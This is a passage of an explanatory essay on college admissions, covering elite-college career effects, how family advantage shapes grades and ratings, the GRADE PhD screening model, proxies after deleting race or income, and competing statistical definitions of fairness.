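Few of the students had reached 33, so the first row is a prediction based on where they worked or studied at 25. The published version (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2026) reports that the chance of reaching the top 1% rises by 50%, the chance of attending an elite graduate school nearly doubles, and the chance of working at a prestigious firm almost triples.

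Working at a prestigious firm is weak evidence of better work. The researchers defined a prestigious firm as one that employs an unusually large share of Ivy-Plus graduates without paying exceptionally high wages. They left out the student's own college when they calculated that share, and the top of the list overlaps with outside rankings of hospitals and research institutions. Still, a firm that prefers to hire from Ivy-Plus colleges would count as prestigious, and students would raise their chances of working there by attending one of those colleges.

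### Why average earnings hardly change

Chetty and colleagues found very little effect on average earnings, as Dale and Krueger had. When they repeated Dale and Krueger's design, which compares students who were admitted to the same colleges but attended different ones, they again found a small effect on average earnings and an increase of about four percentage points in the chance of reaching the top 1%. The two designs therefore agree, and the apparent conflict comes from whether the outcome is average earnings or the chance of reaching the top 1%.

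A simple example shows how both results can hold. Suppose that 10 of every 100 students would reach the top 1% from a state flagship, and that an Ivy-Plus college moves five more of them there, from the 95th percentile of income to about the 99.5th. The chance of reaching the top 1% rises by half. But the other 95 students earn what they would have earned anyway, so the average income rank rises by only

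5 × 4.5 / 100 = 0.225 of a percentile

Students rejected from the waitlist already do well, so their incomes have little room to rise. In a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David J. Deming now has a Substack* (2023), Deming explains that students from good public universities typically have incomes between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

This average is of income ranks. The researchers also found no clear effect on the logarithm of earnings, which gives very high incomes less weight. The result could differ for average earnings in dollars. In the 2023 estimates, 1% of Ivy-Plus students earned more than $1.9 million at age 33, and a few more people at that level could raise the dollar average considerably.

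Part of the career benefit of attending an elite college may come from the people students meet there. Zimmerman (2019), in *Elite Colleges and Upward Mobility to Top Jobs and Top Incomes*, examined how often pairs of former students from elite degree programmes in Chile went on to lead the same firms. The results suggest that ties between classmates from similar backgrounds may play an important role in getting top jobs. A graduate who gets a job through a classmate has benefited from the college but is not necessarily better at the job.

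### Which applicants later did well

An admissions office mainly wants to know which applicants will do well wherever they study. To estimate this, Chetty and colleagues removed the college's own effect, so that they could compare applicants as if all had attended Ivy-Plus colleges. For example, if a rejected applicant went to a college where the share of students who reach the top 1% is three percentage points lower than at an Ivy-Plus college, the researchers added three points to that applicant's chance of reaching the top 1%.

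Waitlisted and admitted applicants with above-median academic ratings from the admissions office were 3.6 percentage points more likely to reach the top 1%, from a baseline of 11.4%, and 6.7 points more likely to attend an elite graduate school, from a baseline of 8.4%. Ratings for activities, leadership and other non-academic qualities predicted neither outcome. Children of alumni were slightly less likely than others to reach the top 1%.

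This is some of the only evidence that connects high school records to careers. SAT and ACT scores predicted later success even among applicants with the same high school GPA, while GPA was almost unrelated to it. Among applicants from the same high school, however, a higher GPA was associated with better outcomes. The meta-analysis of job performance found something similar for graduates of one university. Carla's standing among Tarrow Creek students is therefore more informative than the fact that she and Owen both have a 3.8.

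These applicants were all strong enough for an Ivy-Plus college to waitlist or admit them. As with college graduation, high school grades might predict careers better across a broader group.

### What an admissions office can infer

High school grades are a step further from work than college grades. At the University of California, high school GPA correlated at about 0.40 with first-year college grades. If college grades correlate at 0.21 with job performance, and high school grades predict job performance only through their link to college grades, then high school grades would correlate with job performance at 0.40 × 0.21, or about 0.08. The true figure could be higher, because high school grades may reflect persistence that college grades don't. But a college has little basis for claiming that an applicant with a 3.9 will be a better employee than one with a 3.7.

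Staff should also define what they mean by success when they write a rubric. If a language model is asked to rate an applicant's "potential for success" without a definition, it could easily give more credit for an interest in investment banking than for an interest in teaching.

The careers of a famous college's graduates are a poor guide to the merits of an applicant from that college. Ivy-Plus graduates are more likely than flagship graduates to reach the top 1%, and by the 2023 estimates, about 60% of that gap came from the effect of the college and about 40% from differences between the students. A graduate programme that favoured Ivy-Plus applicants because of the gap would mostly be rewarding them for an advantage the college had already given them. It can judge much of the difference between students from their academic records.

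The benefit of attending an Ivy-Plus college is no reason for that college to prefer Owen either, since any applicant it admits will receive that benefit. Chetty and colleagues found that attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of the same state flagship had similar effects on students with different test scores and family incomes. But low- and middle-income students who are rejected tend to attend colleges that help their careers less, so they gain more from an offer than students from the top 1% do. That could favour Carla if the college wants to admit the students who would benefit most. These studies do not show that people who attended a famous high school, such as Ashby Hall, do better work than others with the same academic record.

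## How grades and school names carry family advantage into a score

Owen attends Ashby Hall because his parents can afford the fees, and Carla attends Tarrow Creek because her family lives nearby. Their GPAs don't show this, but money has affected both. Anyone who scores the two files will give Owen some credit for what his parents paid for, and whether that is a mistake depends on what the money bought.

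### From family income to the application file

Family advantage usually enters a score first through housing. Most American public schools take students from the surrounding area, so families who can spend more on a home have more schools to choose from. The richest can also pay for a private school. The school then limits which courses a student can take. Owen, whose school offers 24 AP courses, can reach a higher weighted grade average than Carla, whose school offers four.

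Money can also raise grades within a school. A tutor might teach integration to a student who is falling behind, or might tidy up a student's lab report. Either could turn a B into an A, but only the first leaves the student better prepared for college calculus. A student with an evening job can get a lower grade because of late homework, despite understanding the subject well.

Counsellors and teachers also contribute letters to the file. Suppose Tarrow Creek's counsellor writes for 120 final-year students, Ashby Hall's writes for 30, and each has 60 hours for the work. That leaves half an hour for Carla's letter and two hours for Owen's. Owen's will probably be more detailed, even if the two students are equally impressive.

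Test scores also vary with family income. Chetty and colleagues calculated that 7.3% of students with SAT scores comparable to Ivy-Plus students' come from the richest 1% of families. Test preparation and repeated attempts may explain part of this. Better schooling probably does too, and to that extent the scores reflect real learning.

### Admission at equal test scores

A college can do little about its applicants' earlier schooling, but it controls how it treats applicants with the same scores. In the admissions records that Chetty and colleagues studied, Ivy-Plus applicants from the top 1% (family income above $611,000) were 58% more likely to be admitted than middle-class applicants (family income of $91,000 to $114,000) with the same test scores. Applicants from the top 0.1% were 2.5 times as likely to be admitted as those middle-class applicants. At five highly selective public universities,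 admission rates at equal scores were essentially the same at every income level.

The average Ivy-Plus class of 1,650 had 261 students from the top 1%. If they had attended at the same rate as middle-class students with the same scores, there would have been 93. The table shows what accounts for the other 168.

| Source of the difference | Extra students from the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Preference for children of alumni | 52 |
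| Higher non-academic ratings | 35 |
| Athletic recruitment | 27 |
| Higher application rates | 34 |
| Higher enrolment rates once admitted | 20 |

The first three rows, which total 114 students, come from the colleges' own admissions practices. The split depends somewhat on the order of the calculation. When the researchers averaged over different orders, admissions accounted for 96 of the 168 students.

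At equal test scores, applicants from the top 1% received higher non-academic ratings, which cover areas such as activities and leadership, and readers rated their letters from teachers and counsellors more highly. They were no more likely than others to receive a high academic rating, so better academic records do not explain the advantage.

High schools accounted for much of this difference. Among students with similar test scores and demographics, those from non-religious private schools were twice as likely to get into an Ivy-Plus college as those from public schools in advantaged areas. About 61% of applicants received high academic ratings, whether their high school's admission rate for students with equal scores was low or high. But the share with high non-academic ratings rose from 15% at the schools with the lowest rates to nearly 40% at those with the highest.

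This does not show what would happen if Carla moved to Ashby Hall, because the researchers did not fully account for differences between the students who attend each kind of school. They also included only schools with at least 40 applicants, which would leave out Tarrow Creek. Disadvantaged public schools did better than advantaged ones on this measure, so the pattern isn't simply that richer schools do better.

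Still, the results suggest that a college should look for family advantage in ratings based on activities and letters. If it asks a language model to rate "leadership" from these materials, the score will depend on the part of the file in which private-school applicants had the largest lead. These are also the ratings that did not predict later career success.

*How Selective Universities Can Increase Socioeconomic Diversity* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post, quotes an estimate from the published version of the study. Removing all three admissions advantages and filling the places with students who have similar test scores would raise the share of students from the bottom 95% of incomes by 8.8 percentage points. The post also points out that these colleges rely on donations, which gives them a financial reason to favour rich families and the children of alumni.

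### When a school bonus counts an advantage twice

Suppose 100 students from school A and 100 from school B apply to a college. Both groups are equally ready, with readiness averaging 3.3 on a scale that matches GPA and a standard deviation of 0.3. Tutoring and close supervision at school A raise grades by 0.2 without changing how students later do at college. GPAs are normally distributed at both schools, with a mean of 3.5 at A and 3.3 at B.

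The college sets a cut-off of 3.6. That is 0.33 standard deviations above the mean at A and one full standard deviation above it at B:

(3.6 − 3.5) / 0.3 = 0.33

(3.6 − 3.3) / 0.3 = 1

About 37% of the applicants from school A pass, compared with 16% from school B. If a reader or a language model adds 0.1 to the GPAs from A because it is a well-known school, A's pass rate rises to 50% while B's stays at 16%. The college has then rewarded the same support twice, first through the grades and again through the bonus.

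A college with a fixed number of places would also have to raise its cut-off. With 53 places, the bonus raises the cut-off to about 3.66, and the college admits about 42 students from A and 11 from B, instead of 37 and 16. About five students from B lose their places to students from A who are no more ready.

The bonus instead corrects an error if school A gives no extra support and simply grades more strictly. Suppose readiness still averages 3.3 at both schools, but teachers at A mark 0.2 lower. Their students' GPAs then average 3.1, and only 5% reach the cut-off. A bonus of 0.1 raises that to 9%, and a bonus of 0.2 raises it to 16%, the same as at B.

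The college can't tell from grades alone which situation it faces. The averages of 3.5 and 3.3 could also arise if students at A were 0.3 points readier and their teachers graded 0.1 points more strictly, and then a bonus of 0.1 would be right. To find out, the college needs past students' first-year results, which Waterloo uses to set its adjustment factors.

### GRADE and the committee it copied

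A college can train a model on its own past admissions decisions instead of on students' results. Such a model reproduces the committee's patterns, including any preference for applicants from certain schools. The best-documented example is GRADE, a system that the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used from 2013 to 2019 to help sort applicants to its PhD programme.

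Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) built GRADE by training a logistic regression on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012 to predict whether the committee would admit or reject each applicant. The training target did not include whether students finished their degrees or did good research, so GRADE did not predict how well an applicant would do in the programme.

The applicant's previous university entered the model in two ways. The first was its record with the committee. There were 714 previous institutions in the data, many with only a few applicants, so the system combined each one's record with a typical rate for rarely seen institutions:

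estimated admission rate = (*α* + past admissions) / (*α* + *β* + past applicants)

With illustrative values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 9, a university with 12 admissions from 40 applicants gets an estimate of 13/50, or 26%, and one that has never sent an applicant gets 10%. GRADE used the log odds of this kind of estimate.

The second was reputation. The researchers surveyed the department's faculty, listed universities as "elite" or "good", and counted all the rest as "other". They also let the model combine reputation with GPA, so that a high GPA from an elite university could count for more.

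The trained model gave more credit for a very high GPA from an elite university, and the admission record of the applicant's previous institution was one of its most heavily weighted features. An applicant from a university whose students the committee had usually rejected therefore started with a lower score. The model would learn the same weight whether the committee had good reasons for those rejections or had undervalued the university.

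Past decisions also reflect how many places were available. GRADE gave lower scores to applicants in machine learning and artificial intelligence because the department had many well-qualified applicants in those areas, so the scores partly measured competition in earlier years. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2026) concerns this general problem, which could make a model less reliable when the applicant pool changes.

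### How the department used the scores

In 2013 the department had 588 PhD applicants. GRADE classed 27 as likely admits, 148 as possible admits and 413 as likely rejects. Committee members had to fully review only the possible admits. For the others, they checked the score and looked for things the model left out, such as publications, awards and unusual home institutions. If they disagreed with the score, they did a full review.

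A full review took about 20 minutes and a check took about a fifth of that. Waters and Miikkulainen estimated that the process took 145 hours instead of 549, a saving of 74%. Full reviews per applicant fell by 71% compared with 2011.

GRADE's saving is easier to establish than the quality of its decisions. It predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly, but the researchers pointed out that a program that rejected everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time. GRADE was much better at finding clear rejections, and could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes.

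"Mistakes" here means disagreements with the committee. In 2013 the reviewers could see GRADE's score before they gave their own, so the score may have influenced the decisions it was supposed to predict. That influence could also have carried into later versions of GRADE, since the researchers expected to train them on each new year's results. The 2012 trial was a cleaner test because reviewers did not see the scores.

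### The criticism and the end of GRADE

Few people outside the department knew about GRADE until its creators prepared to give a talk at the University of Maryland in December 2020. Yasmeen Musthafa, a PhD student in plasma physics, criticised the system on Twitter, and other graduate students joined in. Musthafa told Inside Higher Ed that letters and personal statements are supposed to help applicants with weaker grades, and that GRADE removed that help. The model did use letters, but only as patterns of words. It did not use personal statements because they had not improved its predictions.

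Manish Raghavan, who researched algorithmic bias at Cornell, was surprised that nobody seemed to have compared scores across demographic groups. Steve Rolston, who chaired Maryland's physics department, doubted that a human check was enough, because a low score would affect how the reviewer saw the file. This is a serious concern for the 413 likely rejects, who could be rejected after a four-minute check.

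The university gave two explanations for dropping GRADE. On 1 December 2020, the day of the talk, the department tweeted that it had phased the system out because of its potential to encode bias, according to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020). The Graduate School later said, in a statement published by Texas Standard, that changes in data and software had made GRADE difficult to maintain. It also said that the department had stopped using GRADE in early 2020 and that at least one faculty member had evaluated applicants at each stage.

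Risto Miikkulainen told The Register that, as far as his team could measure, the process "did not add biases". Even if that is true, the main criticism remains that a system can copy a committee's existing preferences.

### Why a weight of zero does not rule out a proxy

Waters and Miikkulainen's main evidence of neutrality was an experiment in which they gave GRADE each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin. The model assigned all three a weight of zero, and the researchers concluded that the department based its decisions on academic merit.

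GRADE could have given ethnicity no weight even if the committee's decisions were biased. Its training method penalised every non-zero weight, so it kept a feature only if the feature improved predictions enough beyond all the others, and it kept just 58 of 427. If the committee had undervalued historically Black universities, for example, those universities' admission records would already reflect much of that bias, and ethnicity might improve predictions too little to be given a weight. Critics raised this possibility and a similar one about women's colleges. The experiment can't settle whether this happened.

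The same mechanism can preserve a preference for rich applicants after a college deletes family income. Suppose a committee used to favour high-income applicants by 10 percentage points over others with the same grades, and gave no weight to their schools. Half of its applicants come from private schools, where 80% are high-income, and half from public schools, where 20% are. A model trained without income will find that private-school applicants got in more often at equal grades, by

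10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 percentage points

It will therefore give private-school applicants a 6-point advantage. Since 80% of the high-income applicants attend private schools, compared with 20% of the others, high-income applicants keep an average advantage of

6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3.6 percentage points

Deleting family income removed about two-thirds of the model's original preference for rich families. Some of the remaining preference is misdirected, because it helps scholarship students at private schools but not rich students at public schools. If the model also has the applicant's postcode and activities, it can estimate the deleted income more accurately.

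### What happened when researchers deleted race and income

Two studies of real undergraduate applications tested deletion. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, trained a model on 13,248 applications to a selective American university in 2019–20. The university had been using SAT scores to decide which applications staff should read first, and the researchers wanted a better way.

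The model had information about race, gender, family income, parents' education and other personal characteristics, but did not use SAT or ACT scores. The researchers then retrained it without those characteristics. The table compares the applicants that each version placed in the top 57%.

| | All applicants | Top group, full model | Top group, characteristics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of eventual admits found | – | 91.9% | 87.1% |
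| Underrepresented minorities | 14.6% | 22.9% | 14.6% |
| Women | 29.2% | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Children of alumni | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

When the researchers removed the personal characteristics, the model predicted the university's decisions less well, and its top group contained fewer women and minority students. The committee may have used those characteristics to help some applicants. The share of children of alumni did not change, because the researchers had left in the field for alumni parents, which mostly helps advantaged applicants.

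In this case, deleting race from the data seems to have removed most of its influence. Minority applicants' share of the top group fell back to their share of all applicants. The remaining data had no school names, essays or letters, so the model had few good substitutes for race.

The study can't show how much influence family income had. The researchers removed income from the data, along with race and other characteristics, and did not report results by income. Fee waiver requests and high school type remained, and either could act as a proxy for income.

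*Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission using Natural Language Processing* (Lee, Thymes and colleagues, 2023) tested whether essays and letters could replace race and gender in a model that ranks applicants. The study used 14,915 applications from 2022–23, the last cycle before the Supreme Court's ruling on race in admissions. When race and gender were removed, the minority share of the model's top tenth fell from 64.2% to 16.1%. The share of that top tenth whom the university had admitted fell from 29.1% to 19.1%.

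Adding all the essays and letters raised the minority share only to 21.4%, and the increase was not statistically significant. Gender was easier to infer, presumably because the teachers' letters contained pronouns such as "she". With the letters but no gender field, women made up 57.5% of the top tenth, compared with 46.8% when the model had race and gender but no letters.

These models relied on word counts and broad topics, so a modern language model might infer race or income from details in the same essays that the older methods missed. Lee, Thymes and colleagues cite earlier research in which the content and style of application essays correlated closely with household income. A college that deletes the income field but keeps the essay therefore still has a good proxy for income.

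### The argument for keeping the information

Deletion can also remove information that a college needs to correct a misleading grade. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a college should first make the most accurate prediction it can from all the relevant information, and then decide how to use that prediction. They add that a college that cares about equality might set different cut-offs for different groups, but would not gain from a less accurate prediction. In their college admissions example, including race in the model could increase both equality and efficiency.

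The two schools from earlier show how this can happen. If the college knows which applicants come from school A, and past results show that support there lifts grades by 0.2, it can subtract 0.2 from their GPAs. It then fills its 53 places with 26 or 27 students from each school. If it deletes the school's name, it can't make this correction and goes back to admitting 37 from A and 16 from B. The correction also raises the average readiness of the admitted students slightly, from 3.65 to 3.67.

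Missing information can put applicants at a disadvantage even when it does not make their grades look too high or too low. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) warns that leaving out data can widen disparities by making predictions more uncertain. A model that accounts for this uncertainty will predict something close to the average when it has little information about an applicant, and an average prediction is too low for admission to a selective college.

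Suppose again that readiness has the same distribution among applicants from two schools, with a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The files from one school explain 64% of the variance in readiness, and those from the other explain 36%. The predictions then have standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.18. With a cut-off of 3.6, about 11% of applicants from the first school pass, but only about 5% from the second. Carla could lose out this way if Tarrow Creek sends no school profile and the college has had hardly any students from there.

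Searching for substitutes for race can also have side effects. California banned the use of race in public university admissions, and UCLA adopted holistic review in 2006 after protests over low minority enrolment. *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* found that the switch to holistic review raised the minority share of admitted students by about three percentage points. But it mostly changed who got in within each racial group. In every group, admission rates fell for applicants with high SAT scores whose family income and parental education were low.

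The argument for keeping information such as family income in a model's input depends heavily on what the model predicts. If it predicts first-year grades, family income can help it adjust for a GPA that understates an applicant's readiness. But if it predicts the decisions of a past committee that favoured rich applicants, the same information helps it copy that preference more exactly.

Including applicants' race, gender and first-generation status in a model does not guarantee fair treatment. Van Busum and Fang (2024), in *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions*, built models that included all three, using about 19,500 applications to the science school of a large urban university. In two of the three datasets, the models wrongly rejected first-generation applicants more often than others, by more than five percentage points, and did the same to non-white applicants.

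If fewer first-generation applicants met the school's standard, a model could reduce its total errors by marking down the whole group, including those who did meet it. Unequal error rates can also arise when a score means the same thing for every group, so unequal rates alone do not prove that a model is unfair.

American colleges can no longer give an applicant an advantage for race, but they can still check scores for racial or economic gaps. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect. A college can withhold family income from the model that scores Carla and Owen and keep it in a separate file. Staff could then see whether applicants with the same academic record but different family incomes receive different scores.

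## What it would mean for an admissions score to be fair

A college that compares its scores across income groups will probably find gaps. Whether a gap is unfair depends on what the college thinks should be equal. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven statistical answers, and group statistics can't capture some others. Most disagreements about admissions involve five standards.

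### Five standards of fairness

One standard is that similar applicants should get similar treatment. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) turned this into a rule. Someone first sets a distance between every two applicants, where 0 means no relevant difference. The two applicants' chances of admission may differ by no more than that distance. If Carla and Owen are 0.1 apart, their chances can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The moral reason is that a rejected applicant can fairly complain if someone just like her got in.

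But the rule doesn't determine which applicants are alike. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of an employer who looks for people willing to accept low pay and treats them all the same. A college that favoured likely donors could also satisfy the rule by treating them all the same.

Any measurement of consistency also depends on how the distance between applicants is defined. *Fairness And Performance In Harmony* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2024) took 870 real university applications and compared each decision with those on the five most similar files. On a scale where 100% means that similar applicants always got the same decision, staff scored 56% to 60% and two trained models scored 75% to 81%. The study calculated similarity from the text of the files, which included the name of the applicant's school, so a model that favoured certain schools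 could have looked consistent.

Calibration means that a given score indicates the same chance of success in every group. Without it, readers would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. For example, a score of 9 might mean an 80% chance for private-school applicants and 60% for others.

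A calibrated score can still ignore what an applicant has done. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point to redlining, in which a bank refuses loans to creditworthy people because of where they live. Suppose 70% of a college's students from private schools succeed and 50% of those from small rural schools do, and that rich and poor students from the same type of school succeed at the same rate. A score of 70 for every private-school applicant and 50 for every rural applicant would be calibrated across income groups, but nothing a rural applicant like Carla did in high school could raise her score above 50.

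*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of admission in every group, because people who can do the work have an equal claim to a place. If a college predicts less accurately for rural applicants, this standard also shifts the burden of that uncertainty from the applicants to the college, which gives the college an incentive to collect better information.

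A college could meet this standard and still neglect the people it was meant to help. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a college could favour the qualified members of a disadvantaged group who had faced the fewest barriers. The standard is also hard to check, because colleges never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done.

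Equal admission rates are easier to check. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this standard well suited to admissions, where a college may want or be legally required to admit equal proportions of different groups. It appeals to people who think talent is spread evenly and that a college place is a benefit every group should share. But Hardt and colleagues object that a college could meet this standard by choosing carefully in one group and admitting unqualified applicants from the other. And if the groups differ in how many would succeed, even a perfect prediction would lead to unequal admission rates.

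The last standard is that a decision should not change when only the applicant's background changes. A counterfactual audit tests one version of this standard by changing a single detail of a file, such as the school's name, and measuring how the score changes. In Carla's file, it would replace "Tarrow Creek" with "Ashby Hall" and keep her grades the same. This detects a bonus for prestige, but it does not account for any advantage that has already affected the grades.

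*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines counterfactual fairness, which goes further by also changing everything that an applicant's background affects. If Carla had grown up in Owen's family, she would probably have had a physics teacher and perhaps different grades. The college should give that Carla the same chance as the real one, because nobody chooses their family.

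Taken literally, counterfactual fairness can require a lottery. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) shows why, using the example of a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score. The applicants with the best chance of admission might have had any other test score if their background had been different. Counterfactual fairness requires their actual chance to equal the average of the chances that go with all those other scores. Since theirs is the highest, the average can equal it only if all the chances are the same, so the college has to admit everyone with equal probability.

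A real file contains more than a test score, but this helps only if it includes something that background does not affect. In one variation, the college also knows applicants' ages and has to choose by age alone. The result also depends on background affecting some people's scores more than others'. If background moved every score by the same amount, as tutoring did in the earlier two-school example, the college could subtract that amount.

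Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to a requirement of equal admission rates across groups. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the two are nearly equivalent. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this.

### Why one score cannot meet every standard

Suppose 150 higher-income and 150 lower-income applicants apply to a college. In both groups, applicants with a high score have an 80% chance of success and those with a low score have a 20% chance, so the score is calibrated.

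| | Higher-income | Lower-income |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 150 | 150 |
| Would succeed | 90 | 60 |
| High scores | 100 | 50 |
| Would succeed, high score | 80 | 40 |
| Would succeed, low score | 10 | 20 |

If the college admits everyone with a high score and no one else, it rejects 10 of the 90 higher-income applicants who would succeed, or 11%. In the lower-income group, it rejects 20 of 60, or 33%. A lower-income applicant who would succeed is therefore three times as likely to be rejected, even though a given score corresponds to the same chance of success in both groups.

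The next table compares three rules the college could use to fill its 150 places, assuming that it always takes the highest scorers within each group.

| Rule | Admitted (higher / lower income) | Share of would-be successes admitted (higher / lower income) | Admitted students who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit all high scores | 100 / 50 | 89% / 67% | 120 |
| Equal chances for those who would succeed | 82 / 68 | 73% / 73% | 109 |
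| Equal admission rates | 75 / 75 | 67% / 75% | 105 |

To give applicants who would succeed an equal chance of admission, the college replaces about 18 applicants who have an 80% chance of succeeding with 18 who have a 20% chance. This greatly reduces the number of admitted students who succeed, because the score has only two levels. A more detailed score would let the college swap applicants whose chances of succeeding were closer together.

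The same conflict appeared in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true because the groups' overall rates differed, at 51% and 39%. In admissions terms, her formula is

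*f* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

Here *p* is the share of a group who would succeed, *v* is the success rate among high scorers, and *m* is the share of would-be successes who get a low score. The result, *f*, is the share of would-be failures who get a high score. In the example, *f* is 33% for higher-income applicants and 11% for lower-income ones. If *v* is the same in both groups but *p* differs, *m* and *f* can't both be the same across the groups.

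Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general result for scores with any number of levels. They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score for those who would succeed, and the same average score for those who would not. Call these averages *a* and *b*. In a calibrated score, a group's average score equals its success rate, so

*p* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

*b* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

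In the example, *b* must equal 1.5 × (1 − *a*) for higher-income applicants and 0.67 × (1 − *a*) for lower-income ones. If *a* and *b* are the same for both groups, the only solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which is perfect prediction. So a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal success rates. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those cases. The theorem applies equally to human readers, so replacing the language model with a committee would not avoid the problem.

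*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly resolves the conflict between calibration and equal error rates by requiring calibration only in the score and equal error rates only in the decisions based on it. But if the groups' overall success rates differ, the students the college admits from each group will also succeed at different rates.

Hedden responds that most of these standards are not requirements of fairness. In Hedden's example, people in two rooms each have a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. In room A, 12 people have 75% coins and 8 have 12.5% coins. In room B, 10 have 60% coins and 10 have 40% coins. A predictor guesses heads for every coin labelled above 50%. Half the coins in each room land heads, and the predictor misses 1 of the 10 heads in room A and 4 of the 10 in room B, but has not treated room B unfairly. Hedden concludes that calibration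 is the only one of the eleven criteria that fairness might require. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects calibration too, arguing that people do not consider a lack of it unfair in ordinary hiring.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises the argument, made in reply to Hedden, that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness rules. In admissions, it matters a great deal whether a prediction reflects everything anyone could know in advance. A coin's label does, but Carla's predicted chance may be 40% only because her school sent no profile. If a college passes over more capable rural applicants because it knows less about them, it can often do something about that.

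Whether a score is fair also depends on how it is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that when a screening test triggers a second look, the important error may be missing people who should have had one. This applies when a college uses a score to choose which files staff read closely. The college should pay particular attention to the 11% and 33%, and have staff read a random sample of low-scoring files in full to see which applicants the score misses.

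Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistics are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. The Landscape study gives some support for this, since disadvantaged applicants received more offers but this did not, on average, change who enrolled.

### The argument for judging applicants in context

A college can't use mathematics to decide which standard to give up. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) shows that many of the statistical standards are special cases of equality of opportunity. People disagree about what that ideal requires. The Nuffield Foundation's *Fair admission to universities in England* (2021) contrasts a traditional view that places should go to the most highly qualified candidates, whatever their background, with the view that universities should judge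 qualifications in light of the circumstances in which candidates earned them.

The argument for judging applicants in context starts from a premise both sides can accept, that ability and effort, rather than family wealth, should decide who gets a place.

Its next premise is that grades partly reflect opportunity, so they can understate what a disadvantaged applicant could do. Critics object that this is guesswork, since nobody can observe how Carla would have done at Ashby Hall. Supporters can reply that colleges can test the claim on past students. The British evidence on A-level grades mostly supports the claim, but the American evidence on GPA mostly contradicts it. An American college would therefore struggle to show that Carla's 3.8 understates her present readiness. It could argue that she will catch up, but the University of Texas records showed little sign of that.

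A college can also use class rank instead of guessing. *Relative notions of fairness* describes the Texas guarantee of admission for the top tenth of each high school class as a way to find ability and ambition without penalising students from poorly funded schools. Carla's class rank is a fact, but the policy still involves a judgement that the top tenth of every school are equally deserving.

The argument also assumes that a college can tell who lacked opportunity. Critics say that school and neighbourhood averages misclassify individuals, such as a scholarship student at Ashby Hall or the surgeon's daughter at Tarrow Creek. Shaffer says English universities sort applicants into broad categories, often by how many people in their area go on to higher education. Using facts about the applicant's own family reduces these mistakes, but school-level facts are still the right evidence for some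 questions, such as which courses the applicant could have taken.

People who object that contextual admission lets in unprepared students are partly concerned for the students themselves. An admissions officer may have seen students from poor schools fail and lose time and money. Boliver, in *Promoting fairer access to higher education*, replies that standard entry requirements typically exceed the minimum needed to succeed at degree level. If so, a college can require that minimum of everyone and consider context only among applicants who meet it. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* adds that colleges should not treat outcomes as fixed. Whether a student passes first-year physics, for example, depends partly on the teaching she receives.

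How convincing this reply is depends on the subject. UC San Diego's remedial mathematics classes show that students with good grades can still lack the minimum preparation for calculus. But a strict requirement can exclude people who never had the chance to meet it. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) models this trade-off between what a requirement reveals about applicants and whom it excludes. An engineering faculty that required AP physics would learn something useful about Owen but automatically reject Carla. It could instead offer her a place with a summer physics course. In Boliver's interviews at 17 English universities, people responsible for admissions were somewhat sympathetic to contextual judgement but reported institutional resistance to lowering entry requirements.

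Someone could accept all this and still deny that correcting for opportunity is the college's job. They might argue that a better remedy would be to give Tarrow Creek a physics teacher. Supporters of the correction reply that Carla is applying now, and that college admission is one of the few times a single decision can greatly change a person's prospects.

Owen has a stronger complaint. He worked hard for his grades believing they would count, and if Carla takes the last place, he loses out because of an inequality he did not create. *Relative notions of fairness* cites the economist John Roemer, who traces such disputes to disagreement about "when the competition starts". If it starts in high school, Owen won under the existing rules, but if it starts at college entry, his extra courses are partly a head start. A college can partly address this complaint by publishing in advance how it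 considers context. But if it rejects Owen, it should not tell him that Carla is better prepared if it actually chose her for what she achieved with less.

### Choosing what counts as success

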